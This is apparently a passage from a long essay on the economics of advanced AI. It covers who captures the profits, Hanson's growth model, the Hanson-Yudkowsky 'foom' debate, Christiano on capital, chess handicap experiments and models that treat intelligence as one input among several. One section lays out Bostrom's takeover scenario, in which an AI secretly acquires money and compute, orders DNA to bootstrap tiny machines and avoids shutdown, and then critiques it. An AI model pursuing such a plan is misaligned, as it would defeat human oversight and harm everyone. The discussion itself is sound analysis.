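The Shapley value shows why both conditions matter. Suppose an inventor and a company with a sales and service network can together earn 100. If nobody can copy the invention, each needs the other and they get 50 each. If the company could develop its own version for 30, it could earn 70 without the inventor, so the inventor adds only 30. They split that 30 equally, so the company receives 85 and the inventor 15. If copying costs 10, the inventor gets 5.

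Teece distinguishes assets that a firm must tailor to the invention from generic ones, such as delivery trucks, which an inventor can hire from many owners. Only the tailored assets are likely to give their owner much of the profit, and that advantage lasts only until someone builds another set. EMI might have had time to train its own engineers and open its own service centres if its patent had held for fifteen years.

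The scanner is one case, chosen because it illustrates the argument, so it doesn't show how often inventors lose the profits from their inventions. But it is a good counterexample to the idea that the firm with the best technical minds will keep those profits. An AI company whose competitors can quickly match its models might end up like EMI, with hospitals, banks or manufacturers keeping most of the profit from its models.

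### Hayek's local knowledge and AI

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued for leaving decisions to people on the spot. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could efficiently direct a whole economy. Hayek replied that no board could ever have that information, because much of it concerns passing local circumstances, such as a vehicle about to travel half empty or a surplus stock that could cover a shortage. Other knowledge is hard to put into words.

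In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) combine this argument with the theory of ownership and ask what happens when AI can collect and use such knowledge. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. A café is useful only to someone who has the local knowledge that goes with it.

As long as only the manager can hold that knowledge, everyone together does better if the manager owns the café. If headquarters owned it, the manager would have nothing to fall back on in a dispute, and so less reason to study the neighbourhood's tastes. Headquarters would gain no bargaining power, because it can't use the café without the manager's knowledge.

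AI changes this because software can learn much of what the manager knows from sales records and transcripts, so headquarters can own that knowledge along with the ovens. Machines can also take in far more of this knowledge at once than human executives can. Once the knowledge can move from the manager to headquarters, the best owner depends on how much the cafés gain from coordination and how well each could do alone.

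Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write λ for the number of times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. They write α for the share of that effort's value, with one café, that the manager could still earn without headquarters. The three parties can join in six orders:

- In three orders, the manager joins before headquarters and has only what the café can earn alone. This is worth α if the manager owns the café and nothing otherwise.
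- In one order, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. This is worth λ if headquarters owns both cafés and 1 if each manager owns one.
- In two orders, everyone else is already there, and it makes no difference who owns what.

Central ownership therefore gives the manager a stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better overall above this threshold. If a manager could earn 20 percent as much alone, coordination has to make the effort more than 1.6 times as valuable, and at 80 percent the threshold rises to 3.4. Central ownership can also be better below the threshold if headquarters' own investments matter enough.

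If there are N cafés and headquarters can track only K of them, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and α still at 20 percent, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than about 4.8 if headquarters can track 25 cafés, but only by more than about 1.2 if AI lets it track all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, especially where local operations depend heavily on one another.

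Some of their assumptions favour headquarters, such as that the two managers can never work together without it. In practice, independent cafés could form a buying group or share a scheduling service. Their assumption that everyone eventually reaches an agreement at no cost favours independent owners. It means that independent cafés eventually coordinate just as well as cafés with a single owner, so ownership matters only through its effect on what people invest beforehand. This ignores that headquarters can give an order while independent owners are still haggling.

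In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that AI could move knowledge from headquarters to local operators. In a franchise, he says, the knowledge that is hard to write down is often in headquarters' marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers many local decisions. AI could give a café owner the forecasting and stock control that only a large chain could previously afford. In the model, this would raise α and so make central ownership harder to justify. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but they think coordination will still favour the centre when local operations are closely linked. Neither side has measured α or λ for real firms using advanced AI, so the disagreement is unresolved.

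Some reasons for local control would remain even with very capable AI. Software may lack data on rare situations, and the law may require a doctor or a pilot to make certain decisions. Distance can matter too. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a reply takes just as long, so a rover's onboard software has to make many decisions.

The historical evidence in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mostly concerns older computers. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a central system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields described the manager's job as "to execute the plan – not to plan". Across American retail, the four largest firms' share rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. Mrs. Fields is good evidence that software can move decisions to head office, but not that it can change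 who owns the shops. The retail figures also fit the prediction, though national chains had other reasons to grow, such as cheaper bulk buying.

Goldfarb also points out that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why only large organisations would get advanced AI. By late 2024, 40 percent of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI. The objection is fair, but using an AI system is different from owning one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted one-person companies worth billions of dollars, and Goldfarb thinks such companies could mean radical decentralisation. The founder would own the company but probably rent the AI, under a contract that left some decisions to the AI's owner. If there were nine equally good suppliers, the founder could switch between them, but a sole supplier could demand half of what the company earned or refuse to serve it at all.

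## First arguments about smarter machines, 1998 to 2023

Economists who studied ownership in the 1980s and 1990s mostly assumed that people did the thinking. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, posted to an internet mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked what would happen if machines could do it instead. He wrote that growth could easily speed up tenfold or more, while wages could fall as fast as computer prices.

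### Wages and growth in Hanson's model

In the fuller paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, every job makes the other jobs more valuable. A computer that takes over one job replaces the person who did it but raises the value of everyone else's work. While computers do few jobs, the second effect is larger and wages rise. Similarly, carriages gave horses more work before cars replaced them.

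Once machines can do any job, employers won't pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. Wages then fall with the price of computers. Hanson's formula for steady growth is:

growth = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, n is the growth rate of the human workforce, and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, β and γ measure how strongly output depends on labour, on ordinary capital such as factories, and on computers. Because the economy reinvests some of its output, the denominator is less than 1, which magnifies every source of growth.

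Hanson gives labour a weight of 0.25 in production, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. He assumes that technology grows at 1 percent a year and the population at 1.5 percent, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year. Output then grows at 4.3 percent a year. When machines can replace workers, labour's weight moves to computers, raising theirs to 0.27. Growth rises to 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

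Most of the jump comes from falling computer prices. If they halved only once a decade, the same formula would give growth of about 12 percent. Growth would also be slower if customers insisted on human service for some things. If human labour kept a weight of 0.05, output would double every 27 months.

With Hanson's main parameter values, wages would fall to about a thirtieth of their starting level within ten years, while an income equal to a fixed fraction of world output would grow about ninetyfold. People who kept their share of the capital could become much richer, but anyone living on wages alone might not earn enough to survive. They would be worse placed than Marx's workers, who also owned no capital but whose labour employers needed.

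Hanson assumes that the economy can produce new capital instantly, so we can learn little from his model about how long it takes to build things. He also sets the elasticity of substitution between computers and ordinary capital at 1, which falls between the two cases in the earlier table. His model, like Restrepo's, leaves out owners who refuse to sell. Aghion, Jones and Jones later explored models in which growth depends on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

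The results are also very sensitive to how technology improves. In one variation, where people get better at making things by making more of them, reducing labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Such a sensitive result is hard to use as a forecast. Hanson called his main version conservative and kept to steady technological progress for that reason. He also cited his separate projection from past growth, in which world output would start doubling every year or two around 2025, with large uncertainties. World output grew by only about 3 percent in 2025.

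### One project or a whole economy

Anyone in Hanson's model can buy machine intelligence at the market price. In November and December 2008, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated whether that was realistic. The institute published their blog posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their nickname for a sudden, huge increase in one AI's abilities. In the scenario they disputed, as Haggstrom (2013) describes it, an AI that is better than people at designing AI builds a smarter one, which does the same, until within weeks or even hours one of them can take over the world.

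Yudkowsky argued that scientists had improved their tools for centuries while their brains stayed much the same. An AI that redesigned itself would improve its own ability to make further improvements, so its gains could build on one another much faster. Those gains could also stay within one project, because the crucial advance might be an insight that rivals didn't have and couldn't buy. The AI would not need to own much at first. If it could invent tiny machines that assemble products and copy themselves, it could turn a little equipment into a lot.

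Hanson replied by imagining a company, UberTool, which claims that its tools are so good at making better tools that it will soon outgrow the rest of the world. He thought investors should be sceptical, since such companies buy most of their tools from others and everyone else's tools are improving too. The closest real case he found was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped his team would use its inventions to invent faster. Those inventions changed computing, but other firms made most of the money from them.

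Yudkowsky objected that Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the work, because people still had to do the difficult thinking. That is a good reason not to treat the tools as a test of self-improving AI, but it leaves Yudkowsky without a historical example of his own.

Hanson also thought that a capable mind needs an enormous amount of separately acquired knowledge. He expected developers to sell or copy pieces of it, so even the leader would depend on others. Farming and industry had each sped up growth without putting one family or firm in charge of the world, because neighbours copied the new methods and traded with those who had them. He thought people who imagined self-sufficient machines forgot how many suppliers an advanced product needs.

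Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence could make growth much faster. They mainly disagreed about whether one project could keep the gains. If Hanson is right, a developer with the best AI still has to bargain with the owners of complementary assets, as EMI did with its scanner. In Yudkowsky's view, the developer can avoid that bargaining by designing replacements for those assets.

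Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that a fairly simple method could overtake centuries of human knowledge. Hanson answered that success at one narrow game is little evidence of how many parts a general intelligence needs. AlphaGo Zero ran on Google's specialised chips, so its success depended on the parent company's hardware as well as on DeepMind's method.

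Yudkowsky later wrote that deep learning had become general much sooner than he had pictured in 2008. He remained confident that AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would "foom", but was less sure about weaker systems.

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned the dispute into a question about returns, asking how much more intelligence an AI gets by using its intelligence to improve itself. A nuclear chain reaction gives the basic idea. Suppose an improvement worth 1 makes possible another worth k, which makes possible another worth k², and so on. If k is 0.5, the improvements total 2. If k is 0.9, they total 10. If k is 1 or more, they continue until something else runs out.

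Nobody knows k for advanced AI, and it could change as the AI improves. Yudkowsky looked for clues in human evolution, computer hardware and chess programs. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees' and made of similar parts, yet people can do vastly more. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that returns to better minds do not fall quickly. Hanson attributed more of the difference to people's ability to learn from one another. If he is right, the same evidence supports his view that useful capability is spread across many minds. Yudkowsky proposed that each side state its expected returns precisely enough that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

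Computer hardware is a difficult test because its makers kept increasing their effort. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* cites a finding that, in several industries with steadily falling costs, production doubled faster than costs halved. Computers may have improved so regularly because firms kept making more of them and working harder on the next generation, even if each improvement became harder to find.

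Physical delays also limit how fast machines can improve themselves. Suppose it takes 18 months to double the speed of chips, and the designers are programs running on those chips. The next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4½, so in theory speed would become infinite within 36 months. Yudkowsky used a similar illustration in 2008. But if design takes only half of the 18 months and building the new factory takes the rest, the second doubling takes 13½ months, the third takes 11¼, and none can take less than 9, however fast the programs run. The pace can then at most double, unless the programs also find a faster way to build. Later work on robot factories addresses how much faster building could become.

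### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined whether a project with a lead in AI could gain control of the world. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead large enough for complete world domination. A project with that advantage could establish a "singleton", his term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

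Bostrom thought this depended heavily on how quickly AI improved. He described the rate of improvement as the effort applied, weighted by its quality, divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. If two projects improve at the same rate but one started six months earlier, the leader is about 19 percent ahead when capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. This calculation assumes that the second project can't catch up by copying the first, and a lead in design ability doesn't bring a proportional lead in the number of factories.

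To get from such a lead to material control, Bostrom's takeover scenario needs several other things to happen:

- The leading project has to stay ahead, so rivals can't copy or steal its system in time.
- The AI has to obtain money, computing power and human help by earning, hacking or persuading. It may have to do this secretly.
- It has to invent something that lets it start with very little equipment. Bostrom describes an example from Yudkowsky in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. An unwitting person mixes the products, which become the first tiny machines and build better ones.
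- Nobody who controls the AI's electricity, chips or buildings can shut it down before it no longer needs them.

Each step replaces one obstacle with a smaller one. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI doesn't need a factory, but it does need a laboratory that will take the order. Laboratories may be plentiful, as planes were at the airfield, but together they could still stop the plan by checking what customers order. Bostrom supports the scenario partly by pointing out that a superintelligence could find better plans than people can. This is a reason not to feel safe after blocking one route, but it is much weaker evidence that an easy route exists.

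An actor with a large advantage may also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not try to conquer the world. Bostrom suggests that a human government might hold back because of moral limits, uncertainty or the difficulty of keeping its own people together, and that an AI might have fewer such reasons. The American nuclear monopoly depended on enormous plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, as well as on excellent physicists.

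### Why early owners might stay in control

In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similarly lasting outcome without a sudden takeover. He begins with a model that he admits does not fit history. In it, people use today's resources to produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls today's resources also controls what they produce. If everyone reinvests everything, someone who starts with 1 percent of the world's resources keeps 1 percent forever. If some people spend more, patient investors slowly gain a larger share.

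He says the main reason this hasn't happened is that people are the most important resource and nobody can fully control the next generation. Children do not reliably share their parents' values. A capital owner receives little of what workers earn. Governments tax large fortunes, and owners die and leave their wealth to people with somewhat different aims.

His figure for income assumes that capital earns about 30 percent of world output, so an owner of 1 percent of the capital gets only 0.3 percent of output. Whether the owner's share of capital then shrinks depends on how much the owner saves compared with everyone else. Suppose the world has capital worth 400 and produces 100 a year, and everyone saves a fifth of their income. After a year, the owner's capital grows from 4 to 4.06 while the world's grows to 420, so the owner's share falls to 0.97 percent. If the owner instead saves all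 their income, it rises to 1.02 percent. Wages therefore make it harder, but not impossible, for an owner to maintain their share.

With machine workers, the owner of 1 percent of all resources also owns about 1 percent of the labour and gets 1 percent of output. The owner can now keep that share constant just by saving at the same rate as everyone else. Owners may also be able to choose their machines' values, and a machine manager could carry out their wishes indefinitely. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel later made a related argument about inheritance, concluding that Piketty was probably wrong about the past but right about the future.

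Christiano's argument about taxation is weaker. He suggests that machines that share their owners' values might win political representation and then oppose redistributing wealth away from those values. But if people keep control of elections, courts and the police, they could still tax the owners heavily.

Christiano called his conclusion plausible but very far from certain, and said he was not arguing that it ought to happen. His model is mainly about how long the distribution would last after the change, and people's shares could shift during the change itself. New technology could make chips valuable and office buildings nearly worthless, and he thought influence might shift to machines whose values nobody had intended. In a follow-up later that year, *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, he again expected much faster growth and very low wages, along with a future not shaped by human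 values alone.

### A queen against a stronger player

People who expected intelligence to overcome a lack of resources often compared humanity to an amateur facing a chess grandmaster. In 2023 an amateur tested the comparison by playing the chess program Stockfish 14 with some of the program's pieces removed. The LessWrong post *When do brains beat brawn in chess* gives Elo ratings of about 1100 for the amateur and 3549 for Stockfish. Even a 400-point advantage means the stronger player is expected to score about 91 percent of the points.

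The amateur won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen, and results were roughly even when it played without its two bishops. The amateur needed about 50 games to win one when Stockfish was missing a rook, and lost every game when it was missing only a knight. Swapping pieces worked well when Stockfish had no queen. Under the usual point values, the amateur started ahead by 39 to 30, and swapping off the bishops and knights made it 27 to 18, which raised the lead from 30 percent to 50 percent. An extra rook was less useful because it starts in a corner, and Stockfish often did serious damage before the amateur could bring it into play.

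Commenters on the post pointed out that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses moves that hold up against excellent replies, so it rarely sets a trap that a weak player would fall for but a strong player would see through. Its developers had also built it for games that start with equal pieces. A good human player who has given up a queen would avoid trading pieces and make the position as confusing as possible.

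Developers working with Leela Chess Zero, a program that learns by playing, then built versions for this kind of game. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the ordinary versions got much worse as more pieces were missing, and sometimes seemed to play as though missing bishops were still there. Special training helped, but more calculation did not always help. *Search-contempt* (2025) found that the earlier program, when playing without a queen, improved only up to about 800 positions examined per move. Beyond that, it began to play like an ordinary engine, which is worse at this task. A new search method added about 150 rating points against people online.

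The specialised programs achieved results that the 2023 experiment gave no reason to expect. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the scores against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. The tournament results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and the score against the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong comes from *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

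| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Human thinking time | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knight | Nakamura | a few minutes a game | 14–2 |
| No rook | Nakamura | a few minutes a game | 9½–4½ |
| No rook | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44½–14½ |
| No rook | players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
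| No queen, opponent missing a knight | Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to win that last challenge, after several other grandmasters had failed. People did much better with more time. Without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of about 2909 in fast games but only 2321 in the long games in Jerusalem, where it still played quickly. Even there, people won only when they played at least 97 percent accurately by the chess site's measure.

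Online scores probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat, according to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, whose author won more often than the data suggested. Even a near-beginner can beat Leela if it is missing enough pieces. A commenter there who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games won on about the tenth try when Leela started without its bishops and knights.

Extra pieces are also worth more to a better player. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a strong master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Material and skill are partly complements in chess because a player has to know how to use an advantage. This makes it hard to name a fixed amount of material that offsets a given amount of intelligence.

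Chess has no obvious equivalent of a factory. Players can add pieces only by promoting pawns, and they can't rent pieces or persuade their opponent's pieces to change sides. They also take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent doesn't get a thousand times as many moves. In the real world, secrecy, alliances and invention could all help a more intelligent side. But its opponent might win by cutting off its electricity, which can't happen in chess, and its plans can fail because of events that nobody had enough information to predict.

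Most economic activity isn't a fight between two sides. A firm with excellent designers but no factory can pay a manufacturer to make its products, and both can gain.

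## Intelligence as one input among several, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed estimating the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. Economists often make similar estimates of what one more worker or machine would add. Such gains depend on the other inputs available. How much a brilliant designer adds to a factory, for example, depends on what else the factory lacks.

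He had in mind an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would have no body, but it could operate laboratory equipment and give people instructions. He rejected both the prediction that such an AI would transform the world within days and the prediction that it would add very little. He guessed at five things that would limit it:

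- The outside world is slow. Cells grow at their own speed, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and fears, as they have with nuclear power.
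- Physical laws set limits that nobody can cross, such as the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first. He thinks greater intelligence will eventually make it possible to get around most of them, though not around physical laws. For example, an AI might design a cell test that replaces one on live animals, or help people build a bigger particle accelerator. He also expects AI to improve itself, but with less effect than many people imagine, because the other limits would remain.

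His best evidence comes from biology, his former field. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of its progress. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people often make these discoveries, and some of the discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

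This is decent evidence that good ideas have sometimes been scarce. But Amodei also says a lack of support from other scientists delayed many discoveries by years. A more intelligent scientist might have waited just as long for funding.

His list covers things that would slow everyone down but leaves out owners who refuse to sell, so it helps more with explaining how fast an AI-driven economy could change than with who would control it. For example, if only one laboratory has the accelerator, its directors can decide whose experiment runs.

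### A ceiling on what intelligence adds

Kording and Marinescu turned Amodei's question into a formula in November 2025. They divide production into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I. A task belongs to the intelligence part if someone could do it remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching are therefore physical, however much thought they take. In Kording and Marinescu's model, total output is:

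Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the physical part matters. The number ρ determines how easily one part can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the two parts are complements.

In this example, τ is 0.5 and P is 1. If ρ is −1, the elasticity is ½ and the formula simplifies to Y = 2I/(I + 1). Under competition, intelligence's share of income is then 1/(I + 1). If ρ is 0.5, the elasticity is 2 and Y = (0.5 + 0.5√I)². The table in the first section comes from these two formulas. When I is 100, output is 1.98 in the first case, with about 1 percent of income going to intelligence, and 30.25 in the second, with about 91 percent going to intelligence.

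Complements always put a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be very high. If the physical part stays fixed and starts with a share s of all income, unlimited intelligence multiplies output by s^(1/ρ):

| Elasticity | Ceiling if the physical part starts with 50% of income | Ceiling if it starts with 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 5 times |
| 0.6 | 2.8 times | 11 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | about 2 million times |

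Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6 as their main value and try others from 0.5 to about 0.9. At 0.9, an economy would need astronomical amounts of intelligence to get near its output ceiling, and a hundredfold increase in intelligence multiplies output by only about 7.5 if the physical part initially receives half of income. So we can't infer much from an elasticity below 1 about whether AI could double output or multiply it many times over.

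Their simulations are mostly about wages. They start with 30 percent of workers in physical jobs and gradually automate the intelligence tasks, while keeping the amounts of AI and physical equipment fixed. Wages rise at first because automation makes everyone's work more productive, then fall as people who used to do intelligence tasks crowd into physical jobs. Kording and Marinescu chose τ = 0.2 and one other weight to illustrate this rise and fall, so the pattern is more an example than a finding. When they raise τ to 0.35, wages never fall. If the amount of AI instead doubles every six months, wages keep rising until they level off near the ceiling.

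One argument for a ceiling is that early chatbots had small effects. In one Danish study, workers who used them saved about 3 percent of their time. In an American survey from late 2024, users reported saving 5.4 percent, or 1.4 percent averaged over all workers. But people had only just begun using these tools, and for few tasks, so early gains would be small whether the eventual gains were small or large.

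A ceiling on output would benefit whoever supplies the physical part. In the example with an elasticity of ½, their income rises from 0.5 to 1.96 as intelligence becomes a hundred times as plentiful. These suppliers include nurses and builders as well as the owners of hospitals and cranes. Kording and Marinescu find that more physical equipment raises these workers' wages, and that more AI also raises them once AI has taken over all the intelligence tasks. Most of the income would go to owners only if workers were easy to replace, for example with cheap robots.

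### Why a sole seller would hold back

Intelligence's share falls to 1 percent in this example only if its sellers compete. Suppose instead that one company sells all the intelligence and has no running costs. With an elasticity of ½, the company earns intelligence's share of income times total output, or 2I/(I + 1)².

| Intelligence sold | Total output | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
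| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The seller earns most when I is 1. Selling all 100 units would nearly double the economy's output but cut the seller's income by 96 percent, so the seller would leave 99 percent of its capacity unused.

A second seller removes this reason to hold back. In the same formula, each of two independent sellers earns most by selling one unit more than the other. Unless they agree to limit sales, both keep expanding until running costs make further expansion unprofitable. Abundance therefore weakens the sellers of intelligence only if they compete. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of a given AI task has been halving about every six months, which suggests that they have competed so far.

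With an elasticity of 2, even a sole seller has no reason to limit its sales, because its income keeps rising as it sells more. It would earn 27.5 at I = 100.

The sole seller could earn much more by charging for access than by charging by the unit. Suppose people can supply I = 1 without AI, and the company's systems bring the total to 100. Switching them off would cut output from 1.98 to 1, so users would together pay up to 0.98 to keep them running. That is almost fifty times what intelligence earns at this level under competition. Access would be worth even more if people had stopped practising the work that AI took over.

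### What infinite intelligence would do for research

New technology could raise the ceiling by improving the physical side, so it matters whether research has a ceiling too. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. The laboratory's rate of progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

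In his model, making machines 1 percent better speeds up progress by s percent, where s is machines' share of the budget. About a third of research spending goes to things other than labour, so a 1 percent improvement in machines speeds up progress by at most about a third of a percent.

Each further improvement in the machines brings a smaller gain. With an elasticity of substitution of ½ between tasks, infinitely good machines would make progress 2.25 times as fast if people still did all their current tasks. Removing the delay in the machine tasks makes the work 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then spend its machine budget on hiring 50% more people, which multiplies the speed by another 1.5.

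One laboratory can do that much more easily than all laboratories together. Benjamin Jones assumes wages stay the same because research is only about 3 percent of the economy, but the world has a limited number of trained researchers. If their number were fixed, the limit would be 1.5.

The limit is also lower if AI can't replace the microscopes, buildings and particle accelerators in the non-labour budget. If AI does half of the non-labour tasks, infinite intelligence makes progress only 1.44 times as fast. Even that would raise productivity growth from 1.8 percent a year to about 2.6 percent. After 150 years at that rate, living standards would be roughly 50 times as high, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

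Progress speeds up much more when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. These are the limits for infinitely capable AI, again with an elasticity of ½ and machines starting with a third of the budget:

| Share of researchers' current tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Amodei's millions of geniuses would therefore speed up research tenfold only if they could do more than half of what researchers do. If they could do 80 percent of it, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as now to reach that speedup. The speedup depends more on how many kinds of work AI can do than on how well it does them.

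This also affects whom an AI developer has to bargain with. Benjamin Jones expects enormous gains in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest gains in drug development. A developer could produce theorems with its own computers, but it would need doctors, patients and a regulator's permission to test a drug.

The elasticity of ½ comes from a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of how teams of people with different abilities performed in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. He also gives an example from economics, where a computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the field has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that when one task gets faster, the others still limit progress. It is weaker evidence about a machine that could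 also choose the question, find the data and check the answer.

### Weak links in the whole economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, machines can fully replace people within a task, but no amount of one task can replace another. Switching a task to machines brings no gain by itself, because firms switch as soon as machines and workers cost the same. The gain comes in later years, because machines improve faster than workers. The paper estimates that the difference has been at least 3 percentage points a year.

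They calculate that 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers may change. An earlier abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), puts the gap at 5 points or more, but it compares machines with a broader measure than workers' productivity.

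Jones and Tonetti then project growth forward. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, though only after machines take over the last weak links. No real economy could have infinite income, but the difference between the two projections shows how much growth depends on the speed of automation.

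Critics mostly expect that to happen sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because its author expects earlier automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to economists treating weak links as serious constraints. A better estimate of the elasticity would not settle this dispute, because people who agree on the elasticity can still disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

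Non-physical inputs can also limit output, as they do in software, where a finished program needs no factory. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose study MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Something other than writing code was holding releases back, perhaps testing or deciding what to build. Downloads may have lagged because users have limited time and attention.

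These figures don't determine the elasticity. Suppose coding rises to 2.8 times its old level and releases rise to 1.3 times theirs, while other work stays the same. An elasticity of ½ fits if coding initially made up about 36 percent of the value of the work, and an elasticity of 2 fits if it made up about 21 percent. The 180 percent is also the top of a range, so it may not describe the same developers as the 30 percent. And companies that have just sped up their coding may later find ways to speed up the rest.

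Weak links also give some people more power than their incomes suggest. Charles Jones points out that damage to one link can be very costly, and he worries about someone using AI to hack the financial system. An owner who stops supplying an essential input could do similar damage, even if that input accounts for only 1 percent of national income, because production would stop without it.

### Water pipes and precision mirrors

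The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, goes further than these economists and denies that a lack of intelligence limits growth today. He argues that people collectively have more cognitive ability than ever, and that growth depends on building real objects. But more intelligence could still help, just as more doctors could help a country that has a record number of them and still has long waiting lists.

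He also argues that economies growing at 10 percent a year would soon run out of land, water and energy. That would be true if each extra unit of output needed as much of these as before, but better designs can reduce the amount needed. His stronger argument is that product designers have to build something, watch it fail and try again, and that no simulation can replace this. Amodei accepts that experiments take time, but he thinks AI could learn more from each one and so need fewer of them.

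Fukuyama's best example is drinking water. Engineers already know how to build a good municipal water system, but many poor cities don't have one. Residents don't want to pay higher charges, unions want to protect jobs, and shopkeepers don't want the street dug up. In some places armed gangs buy water cheaply, resell it at extortionate prices, and would attack anyone who threatened the business. A superintelligent machine might understand all this and be unable to change it. A lack of pipes isn't the main problem either. The people who can stop the work hold the power, which supports the view that authority and force matter more than intelligence or production.

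The economist Noah Smith takes a position between Fukuyama's and the optimists'. In his newsletter, Noahpinion, he accepts that there may be little to gain from making a single mind smarter. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which hardly helps once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Smith still expects large gains because computers can do things that even very clever people can't.

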